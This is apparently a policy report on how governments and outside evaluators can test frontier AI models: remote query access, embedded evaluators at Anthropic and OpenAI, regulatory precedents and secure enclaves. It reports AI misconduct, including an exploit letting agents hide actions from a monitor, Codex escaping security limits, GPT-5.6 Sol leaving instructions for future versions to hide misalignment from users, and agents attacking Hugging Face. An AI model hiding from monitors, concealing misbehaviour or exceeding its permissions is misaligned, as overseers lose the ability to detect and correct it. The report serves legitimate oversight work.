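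Details of a test could leak through a government's contractors as well as through the developer's logs. SpecterOps (2026) announced on 5 November that it had joined OpenAI's partner network. Five days later, AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra on a range that SpecterOps had helped build. Nothing suggests that SpecterOps passed on any details, but a government that negotiates strict terms for the developer's logs should ask its contractors for similar promises.

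### Limits that can distort a result

Rate limits matter more for agents than for written questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used about 79,000 tokens a minute. If the developer had capped the account at an illustrative 100,000 tokens a minute, AISI could have run only one attack at a time at full speed, and twelve would have taken nearly eight days. AISI had four days, enough for about six. Six successes in six attempts would support a success rate of at least about 61%, compared with 78% for twelve in twelve.

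A short testing window can make a model look less capable than it is. GPT-6 Astra's median time across its eleven successes was 42.6 hours, so a 40-hour limit would have turned at least six of them into failures. Short windows also leave little time to correct mistakes. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, four days after AISI's testing ended. If AISI had found the router error on the last day of testing, it would have had little chance to repair the range and repeat the runs before release.

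Filters left on by mistake are harder to notice. OpenAI reports that, in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An evaluator who accidentally tested the public versions could therefore mistake the newer model's refusals for weaker hacking ability. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk, and an automated system not set up to exempt the test would treat four days of attacks on a network as suspicious.

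An obvious refusal is easy to catch, but a filter that blocks one step in a run of several hours is harder to notice if the model then tries a worse method, because the final score looks like a lack of skill. To guard against this, evaluators can send, at the start and end of the test, a few requests that the public version is known to refuse, and search the transcripts for refusals. They also need someone at the developer who can fix the setting quickly.

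Zero Energy needed only text input and output, but a test for concealed abilities or behaviour may need functions that the interface does not offer, such as fine-tuning or prompts outside the chat format. Even complete transcripts can leave important questions unanswered. After the July test, AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and described the evidence as mixed. Access to the model's internals might have helped to settle this.

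### The case for developer hosting

The case for this arrangement rests on three claims. The weights stay with the developer, so the test creates no new copy that could be stolen. The developer already has the hardware and the engineers. If queries alone don't reveal enough, the developer can add functions to the interface. If all three claims are true, moving the model to a government building adds cost and risk for little benefit.

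Query access seems to protect the weights better than a transfer does, because a transfer creates a second copy that could be stolen. But it doesn't prevent harm from the tools a tester gives the model. In July, the harm could have come from the agents' tools, which AISI was running in its own environment with internet access. Evaluators therefore seem to need a well-contained test environment wherever the model runs. OpenAI has said it will give outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk evaluations, which suggests that it also sees the tester's side as part of the problem.

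The claim about hardware and engineers is strong in the short run, because a pre-release test may last only a few days and a government could easily spend that long getting an unfamiliar model to run properly. But a government that tests on the developer's servers depends on the developer for computing power, technical help and the model itself. A developer can withhold a model entirely, as happened to the AI Security Institute (AISI) in autumn 2026. AISI says it has substantial funding and computing resources, so a lack of hardware may not always be the obstacle.

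Defenders of query access can answer that chips are easier to buy than knowledge of an unreleased model, and that a contract can reserve computing power and engineers' time. Such a contract would deal with rate limits and slow support. It would help less if the developer declined to take part, although a developer that refuses query access is unlikely to hand over its weights voluntarily.

The claim that the interface can be extended to give deeper access is the weakest of the three, because developers often haven't extended it. Each new function takes engineering time and gives the developer another chance to refuse. Requests for deeper access also reveal more about the test to the developer. To fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, for example, evaluators have to upload their training examples, which may be their most sensitive material.

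Many tests, however, do not need the deeper functions. If AISI did use query access for Zero Energy, an ordinary exchange of text was enough to reveal a capability that no one had demonstrated on such a range before. Developers already sell fine-tuning for some models. Query access works well for testing capabilities that a model displays when asked, but less well when a model hides them, unless the developer agrees in advance to offer fine-tuning on the model under test.

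The argument also holds only if the government can accept that the developer may see the test. When the test uses a fictional company's network, the government can accept that risk and limit it by contract. If the questions are classified, officials cannot send them to an ordinary commercial server, so better rate limits and a deeper interface won't help.

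## Evaluators working at the developer's offices

Evaluators can also work at the developer's offices, on its machines, while the weights stay with the developer. They can see much that they couldn't through an API, such as how the company trained the model, how employees already use it, and whether anyone responds when a monitor raises an alarm. Classified test questions are still a problem, because the evaluators would still have to enter them on a company computer.

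Anthropic and OpenAI both started programmes of this kind in 2026. The evaluators work for private organisations, not governments, but their experience gives some idea of what officials could learn from the same access.

### A visit, an inspection or a desk in the building

In the simplest arrangement, evaluators visit for a few days or weeks to use a model or tool on a company machine. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to test the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Both researchers had escorts and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. They also found a possible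 way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get past security limits and act with its user's full permissions. OpenAI says it has patched all flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

Two people probably found so much in three weeks because they could read internal code and question some of the engineers. Remote testers have less access. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided API access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, along with a set-up guide and answers to a questionnaire. METR could not have used any of these to search the monitor's code for gaps.

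In a scheduled inspection, the two sides agree on the questions, and the inspectors mainly review the company's records and interview its staff. They can do much of this remotely. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts of its argument that two Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage.

METR's later study of how fast Anthropic was progressing used more internal evidence. Anthropic supplied data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, which outsiders could not have obtained through a public API. But Anthropic redacted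 much of the detail. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

An embedded evaluator stays much longer and can follow up on problems that weren't on the agenda. The table shows what each form of access can typically reveal, though a particular agreement may allow less.

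| | Remote test | Short visit | Scheduled inspection | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Checkpoints the company supplies | Usually little | Records of past runs | Runs in progress, with their data |
| Use inside the company | Nothing directly | Whatever the visit covers | Logs and incident reports | Everyday use and new problems |
| Monitoring | Nothing directly | How the system handles an attack | Past alerts and procedures | Whether staff act on alerts |
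| Security practice | Nothing directly | A brief impression | Policies and audit results | Whether staff follow the policies |
| Conversations | A few contacts | Selected staff | Formal interviews | Repeated, informal discussions |

### The programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). By 15 October, METR had begun receiving what Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), calls "employee-like access".

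Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. The company withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share details when there is a strong enough reason.

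Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. In the middle tier, they get more information and the right to publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Depending on what each assessment needs, the organisations receive some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the work also supports its commitments under a White House accord on independent assessment.

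| Evaluator | Host | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Employee-like, with the exceptions above |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Lowest tier |
| Accenture (Faculty) | Anthropic | Models' capabilities, alignment and safeguards | More limited than METR's so far |
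| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records and approved staff |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | Checkpoints, training transcripts and monitoring records for that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Resources chosen for that assessment |
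| Goodfire, which studies models' internals | OpenAI | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | Models' internals |

In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. Records of what earned a reward can show whether training encouraged bad behaviour.

According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. That is up to 24 person-months, compared with about six weeks for METR and Redwood's summer visit. METR's assignment at OpenAI covers a single run, but METR can set its own priorities within it.

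### How close this comes to an employee's access

Altman said in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the November agreements fall far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

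Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to hide information merely because it is unfavourable.

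The rule for other employees is more worrying. If someone who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who thinks a manager ignored a warning therefore couldn't discuss it with Apollo without OpenAI knowing first. That could discourage the people an embedded evaluator most needs to hear from.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the list and have a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and their planned work but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise.

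He seems right on these terms. Whether the shortfall matters depends on what the evaluator is trying to find out. To learn whether training rewarded deception, Apollo probably needs training records more than Slack messages. But an evaluator looking for problems that nobody has named yet would learn a great deal from ordinary conversation. Anthropic's arrangement with METR suits that purpose better, though Anthropic's other evaluators do not have the same access.

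### Who pays

Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity.

Accenture also does other business with Anthropic. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the two companies run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but a harsh report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales.

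METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it model access and free usage. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists Britain's AISI among METR's public funders, so some government money may already support private evaluators who work inside an AI company.

Goodfire's independence is less clear. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may be useful to OpenAI without giving the public much of an outside check.

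### Why the final checkpoint may be too late

Companies have usually brought in outside evaluators after training, shortly before release. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that people in the field consider this inadequate because it cannot catch scheming during training or risky use inside the company. Many researchers, including some at Apollo, believe that permanent outside observers could have prevented this summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

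Apollo's argument for earlier access is strongest for harm that happens before a final checkpoint exists and for behaviour that later training hides or removes. During training, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to conceal mistakes and misaligned behaviour from users. An evaluator who sees only the finished model might never learn that this happened or what encouraged it.

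A model can also score reassuringly on a safety test because of its training data. John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, has said that outsiders need employee-level access to establish whether a company trained a model specifically to do well on a test of whether it resists shutdown.

Another case from OpenAI supports the argument less strongly. In July the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after internal use revealed new kinds of failure (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). Its pre-deployment tests had missed them. The persistence that let the model work for long periods also gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, according to Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026). Longer and more realistic tests of the finished model might have caught the same failures, so the timing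 of the tests may not have been the main problem.

OpenAI's own monitoring found those failures. Outsiders might not have found them sooner, and Apollo Research accepts that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders realistically could. It argues that detecting scheming takes different skills, which a specialist group can develop and use at several companies. An outside group can also examine secret material and publish only its conclusion, which would make the company's claims more credible. But a specialist group can pool expertise this way only if many developers take part.

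Governments can act on part of this argument without permanently stationing evaluators at the company. AISI has proposed testing at intervals throughout a model's life, for instance when a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks. The developer could supply those checkpoints through an API. Officials would still lack the training records and employees' explanations, but they would no longer have to wait for the finished model.

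### When access produces evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that outside evaluators' results are useful. An evaluator can have building access, a laptop and staff contacts and still lack the evidence to support a conclusion.

Apollo's pilot shows how much depends on the choice of records. It will assess four claims:

- that training did not encourage subversion, meaning attempts to undermine the controls on a model
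- that strong tests do not bring out subversion
- that models have not attempted it during internal use
- that the safeguards could detect the reasoning behind it

If Apollo checked the third claim by reading only the sessions that OpenAI's monitor had flagged, it could confirm that those sessions were harmless, but it would learn nothing about attempts the monitor had missed. METR and Redwood had already found a way for agents to hide actions from that kind of monitor.

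A random sample of unflagged sessions would give better evidence. If 3,000 sampled sessions contained no attempt, evaluators could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 1 in 1,000, by the same calculation as for clean test runs. This assumes that the reviewers would recognise an attempt and that the company's records are complete. Evaluators would also need to draw the sample themselves, since the developer could leave out the sessions that mattered.

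Six people can read only a small part of what a large company produces. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said such a team would spend most of its capacity just keeping up. His claim that six people "cannot audit" a frontier lab is too sweeping, because two people found serious flaws in one system in three weeks. But it is a fair warning not to be reassured when the team reports nothing about the rest of the company.

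### What would change if the evaluators were officials

Officials with security clearances could bring knowledge that private evaluators lack. An official who knew which step in a weapons programme was hardest could look for it in a company's logs without typing a classified question into the model. The official would still have to search carefully, because the company could see which records the official examined.

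In the United States, it is a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority. This might reassure a company that fears leaks, as might the fact that officials don't work for rival AI companies, although they may join one later. It is also a crime to knowingly lie to a federal agency about an important fact, which might make the company's staff more careful to answer accurately.

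Government evaluators might also make staff less candid. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A company in that position would worry that an official's notes could become evidence against it, and would probably want lawyers at interviews. Private evaluators may learn more by talking informally with staff, if the company allows it.

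Working for a government would not by itself give evaluators more access. CAISI has no general right to enter a developer's offices, so a company could offer it the same approved list of employees that Apollo received. Officials could gain more access if their agency had a legal right to inspect and could penalize refusal. Even then, the agency would need enough skilled people to use that access well, as bank supervision shows.

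### Resident examiners at large banks

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners are public officials with legal powers, work in much larger teams, and have a mixed record.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. That year the bank lost more than $6 billion on trades in its Chief Investment Office, in the London Whale case. A Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that the bank had failed to tell the OCC about the trading portfolio's growth and losses. It also criticised the OCC for not investigating repeated breaches of the bank's own risk limits. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later reported that the New York Fed had recognised risks in the Chief Investment Office and planned to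 examine it in 2008 and 2010, but did neither examination.

Wells Fargo employees opened large numbers of accounts without customers' permission. The OCC knew by January 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints related to sales incentives at the bank, but the agency's own 2017 review found no evidence that examiners had investigated the root cause at the time. Regulators did not announce major penalties for the unauthorized accounts until 2016.

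In both cases the examiners had warning signs and the power to ask for more, but did not follow up. These cases may make the system look worse than it is, because examiners' findings are confidential and the problems that banks fix rarely become public. Still, they suggest that an AI agency would need firm rules for acting on warnings as well as on-site staff.

### The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre

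Britain's Huawei centre is closer to the AI programmes in one respect, because the company it examined paid for it. The centre opened in Banbury in 2010 to look for security flaws in the Chinese company's equipment before and during its use in British telecoms networks. Huawei employed the staff, who held British security clearances.

In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself and said that the centre's staff should work for GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. A government review decided to keep them as Huawei employees, partly so that they would retain full access to the company's equipment, code and designers, but gave GCHQ a bigger role in senior appointments. From 2014 an oversight board chaired by a senior GCHQ official reported each year on the centre's work, and outside auditors checked its independence from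 Huawei's headquarters.

The centre found problems, and the board published critical conclusions. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance that all national security risks from Huawei's equipment were being managed. A year later it reported serious faults in the company's software engineering and no material progress on the problems it had raised before. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, did not think Chinese state interference had caused the faults.

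Huawei's funding of the centre clearly didn't prevent harsh findings, and government oversight, public reports and an independent audit probably helped. The board had less success in getting Huawei to fix its engineering. For much of the equipment, the centre also couldn't confirm that the source code it had examined produced the software running in British networks.

Evaluators of AI models could face the same difficulty if the checkpoint they study differs from the version in use. They would need a reliable way to check that the two match, such as a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights and a record of the settings used with them.

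### Escorts and familiarity

Evaluators who spend months inside a company may start to see problems as their hosts do. In 2009 David Beim, a Columbia professor, reviewed bank supervision for the New York Fed and described a culture of deference towards the banks. One interviewee reported seeing signs of capture within three weeks of starting the job.

AI evaluators could be at least as vulnerable. They often share a professional background with the people they assess, may want to work for them later, and may need a good relationship to be invited back. Rotating evaluators regularly would reduce the risk, but each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems. Evaluators could also ask colleagues outside the company to challenge their conclusions. Anthropic's confidentiality rules make that harder, because even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see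 the embedded team's work.

Escorts and company-controlled devices are meant to stop evaluators from taking secrets to a competitor. This concern is reasonable, since the same organisation may work with several developers. But an escort also lets the company see which lines of enquiry the evaluators are pursuing, and an engineer may be reluctant to criticise a safeguard while an escort is present. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a three-week visit, but over several months they would defeat much of the purpose of working at the developer's offices.

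A workable compromise would be to give evaluators free access to agreed systems and parts of the building, but have them work on devices that cannot export files. The company could log their activity but open the logs only if it suspected a leak, with someone outside the company present. Employees would also need a private way to contact the evaluators. Without one, an employee with a serious concern would have to trust the company to pass it on.

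## Secure enclaves and remote research environments

When officials query a model remotely or at the developer's offices, machines the developer controls process their questions. If the developer instead sends the weights to the government, it has to trust officials with its most valuable property. Secure enclaves could avoid both problems by running the test in a part of a computer that neither side can see into. Remote research environments use simpler technology that protects the model but does much less to hide the test from the developer.

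### How an enclave works

Computers usually encrypt files on disk and messages in transit, but they decrypt data in memory in order to work on it. Whoever operates the machine can therefore read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how an enclave closes this gap. A test goes roughly like this:

1. One side supplies or rents a machine with suitable chips and starts the enclave. The processor creates a new key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The key stays in the chip, which destroys it when the enclave stops.
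2. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. These fingerprints are called measurements.
3. The processor signs a report of the measurements, using a private key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip. This signed report is the attestation.
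4. The developer and the evaluator check the report separately. Each verifies the signature, makes sure the report is new, and compares the measurements with the ones it expects.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave. Either side can also store a locked copy on the machine beforehand and release the key only at this point.
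6. The enclave runs the code that both sides have approved.
7. The enclave sends the agreed output to the agreed recipients, which may be one side or both, and then shuts down and deletes everything else.

To check the measurements, each side needs to know what they should be. If the source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, anyone can build the software and compute the expected hash. The chip maker keeps the code for the lowest layers secret, so both sides have to trust that part.

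*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, points out that attestation proves which code loaded, not that the code is correct. If both sides approved a test program with a bug that wrote the questions to an open log, the program would still pass attestation.

The method can keep each side's information secret from the other. Trask and colleagues explain this with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires could agree on a short program that takes two numbers and outputs only the name of the richer one, check that an enclave is running only that program, and then enter their balances. In what the report calls a double-blind evaluation, the model weights and the test questions replace the balances.

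AI evaluations are harder because the code may be secret too. The program that runs a model can reveal its architecture, and the evaluator's scoring code can reveal what officials are looking for. Under the proposed solution, the developer and the evaluator can each black out sensitive parts of their code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

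### The trial by OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic

OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic tried an early version of this approach in 2024, using an enclave in Microsoft's cloud. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes it as the first practical test of Nvidia's H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation across two organisations. No real secrets were at risk, because GPT-2, an open model from 2019, stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, stood in for AISI's confidential tests.

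Each side first provided a mock version of what it wanted to protect, so that a researcher could write the evaluation code without seeing the real version. Staff at AISI and Anthropic then reviewed the code and the rules for its use, and both had to sign their approval before the code could run. Anthropic could see the code that fed AISI's questions into the model, but not the questions themselves. The researcher could see the model's entire architecture, which a company would be unlikely to accept for an unreleased model, though it was harmless with GPT-2.

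*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) puts the running time at under two hours. By the team's own account, it was much shorter. The whole process of writing and approving the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call. Moving the model and data into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. These figures are little help in predicting how long a real test would take, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and the dataset had five rows.

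The trial showed that a government body and a company could agree on a computation and have the hardware enforce their agreement. It did not resolve how to spread a large model over many enclaves, how to hide its architecture or how to make the process easier to follow. Beers and Toner concluded that the largest models would need significant engineering work but that the basic research problems had been solved. The team was more cautious about large clusters, where it warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. It said this problem still needed research.

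### CAISI's agreement and the first test with real secrets

CAISI's March 2026 agreement with OpenMined is for joint research using the nonprofit's PySyft software. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives national security as one reason for secrecy, but the only specific uses it mentions are measurements of AI's impact, for instance on workers' productivity. The announcement names no developer, model or trial date, and the agreement doesn't give CAISI access to anyone's model.

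In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave for a test with real secrets on both sides. They said the method would be particularly useful for cybersecurity tests and for government bodies. The model was proprietary, but it ran on a single H100 chip and was far from the most capable model available at the time.

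Two evaluators tested a proprietary Google DeepMind model without seeing its weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their prompts or the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used prompts that no model had ever processed. The prompts came from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons and covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context, so at least one government evaluator has now tried this method on a proprietary model.

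The pilot required more trust in Google than "double-blind" suggests. Google's software for running Gemini included proprietary components, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering work. The evaluators therefore couldn't inspect all of the code, and the agreed list of safe functions couldn't cover all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system exactly to confirm its measurements, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

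Google also owned the cloud. Trask and colleagues argue that enclaves are safe as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude, but here the cloud provider was the company that wasn't supposed to see the questions. A government could fix this by insisting on a different cloud and verifying the attestation itself. The unreadable code is a harder problem because it may contain what a developer most wants to hide.

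### Remote research environments

The operator of a remote research environment vets the evaluators, gives them accounts with approved tools, and checks any results before releasing them. Statistical agencies have long let researchers work on confidential records in much the same way. The operator could be the developer or an organisation that both sides trust.

One of the closest examples is a 2023 study of the video platform Dailymotion, in which outside researchers tested whether its recommendation algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Beers and Toner describe how the company loaded its data onto a secure server and gave the researchers mock data for writing their code. The researchers submitted the code with an explanation of their method, and Dailymotion reviewed it and let it run. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive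 videos. Because they never saw the data, the project avoided a lengthy legal review.

However, the researchers had to trust Dailymotion a great deal. The company chose the data and saw the question before agreeing to answer it. Beers and Toner mention checks that could stop a company from deleting records or swapping in a different model, but only as future possibilities.

| | Secure enclave | Remote research environment |
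|---|---|---|
| Who can read the test questions | Only the evaluator, if the hardware and code are sound | The evaluator and whoever operates the environment |
| What keeps the weights inside | Encryption and rules that both sides approve | Restricted accounts, a ban on downloads and output checks |
| Whom the evaluator must trust | The chip makers, whoever has physical control of the machine and whoever reviewed the code | The operator, both to keep the test secret and to supply the right model |
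| What happens when the evaluator has a new idea | New prompts can run at once, but new code needs approval | New analyses can often run at once if the tools allow them |

If the developer operates the research environment, the evaluator has better tools than with query access but is otherwise in much the same position. That may be enough for studying whether a model behaves deceptively, since the questions often aren't secret, but not for a classified weapons test. The two methods can also be combined by placing the research environment inside an enclave.

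### Proposals for deeper access

Both enclave trials were black-box tests. Access to the model's internals through an enclave is still mostly a proposal.

In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site evaluation but considered it not yet feasible, so they focused on remote access. They note that several useful methods, including some that alter activations, need access to only one layer of a model at a time. A developer could therefore open a few layers, or permit a few operations, without exposing the whole model. Methods that trace how a behaviour arises across the model need broader access.

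The 2024 trial team suggested NNsight, a tool for writing experiments on a model's internals and running them later. It could let evaluators propose an experiment without first learning the architecture. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. This could reduce what leaves the company, but the auditor would need a reason to trust the AI. If the developer supplied it, the auditor would be little better off than with a summary by the company's staff.

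Such proposals seem technically plausible, but a developer has to prepare its software before a test begins. The Gemini pilot suggests this could take a lot of work, since Google did not manage to replace its proprietary components even for a simple test of prompts and answers.

### Large models and slower tests

The H100 chip in the Gemini pilot had 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Its weights alone would need 13 such chips, and running it would take more memory. Both sides would have to verify the whole cluster, and the chips would have to encrypt the data passing between them. Trask and colleagues name clusters of this kind as their next milestone.

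Speed looks like a smaller problem. Nvidia engineers put the slowdown below 5%, which would add at most 46 minutes to a 15.4-hour run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's Zero Energy test. A large cluster may slow down more because its chips exchange a lot of encrypted data.

Companies may solve some of these problems before governments do, because they now have a business reason to build the necessary equipment. Google Cloud says that it uses enclave technology on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to support Apple's private AI service, though this doesn't prove that a secret frontier model could run across a cluster.

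### Approving code before anyone knows what it will find

Good testing often involves following hunches. Anthropic wrote that, in its work with CAISI and AISI, repeated testing and sustained collaboration helped the outside teams find more complex vulnerabilities than single evaluations did. The company was in daily contact with the teams at critical stages.

In an enclave, the evaluator can change its prompts as often as it likes once both sides have approved a program that passes prompts to the model and returns its replies, because prompts are data. Changing the code is slower because both sides must approve the change. In the 2024 trial, the parties spent almost 27 minutes agreeing on a simple computation. At that rate, 50 changes would take more than 22 hours of meetings, and reviewers would probably need longer for unfamiliar code. After the Gemini pilot, Trask and colleagues thought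 that legal agreements and code review were now a bigger obstacle than computing power.

Hiding the test also prevents the developer from watching how officials use a version of the model with reduced safeguards. Both sides could approve a small monitoring program that runs inside the enclave and reports only specified events, such as an attempt to contact an address outside the test.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help contain an advanced model during a cyber test. If the model altered its own weights or the software around it, the measurements would no longer match and the machine would stop. This would need additional safeguards, because the machine measures software as it loads and could miss later changes by the model unless the system kept checking.

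### What the output can reveal or hide

The parties also have to decide what may leave the enclave. Limiting the amount of output protects the weights far better than it protects the test questions or a short description of the model's architecture. With a cap of one megabyte a day, it would take about 2,700 years to smuggle out the trillion-parameter model above, but a test of 1,000 questions with 500 characters each is only half a megabyte and could leave within a day.

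The easiest way to protect the questions is to send the results only to the evaluator. The developer may object that it then can't check whether the results contain parts of its model. But if the developer reads the results first, it could often guess the questions from the model's answers. It would also learn about bad findings before the government did, and might be able to withhold them.

Both sides could instead approve a program that releases only summary scores, but these could unintentionally hide important findings. For example, a model might respond safely to 98% of 1,000 dangerous questions, with all 20 failures among the 25 questions about one nerve agent. Evaluators would need scores for each topic and the full text of at least the failures. The Gemini pilot avoided this problem because AVERI's staff could decrypt the model's outputs and assess them directly.

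### Physical attacks and other weaknesses

In 2025, academics published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that made enclaves look less secure against anyone with physical access to the machine. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that TEE.fail works against the latest enclave products from both companies and that the equipment costs less than $1,000. The researchers extracted secret keys, including some used for attestation. With those keys, an attacker could also defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips and run a model outside any enclave, while the other party received an attestation report that looked genuine.

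When the attack became public, there was no evidence that anyone had used it outside research (The Hacker News, 2025). AMD told customers it did not plan a fix because its product was never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position. Intel does say that an optional mode on newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and in December 2025 AMD released mitigations for a different flaw that also required physical access (AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). But TEE.fail and Battering RAM exploit the way current processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that fixing this requires new hardware and that waiting for it isn't realistic.

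Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine. Tom's Hardware reported on a flaw in AMD systems that allowed a malicious cloud host to read protected memory and forge attestation reports. Another team claimed that a malicious host could infer sensitive data from machines that use Intel's protection. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that software inside the enclave can prevent this if its developers follow Intel's security guidance.

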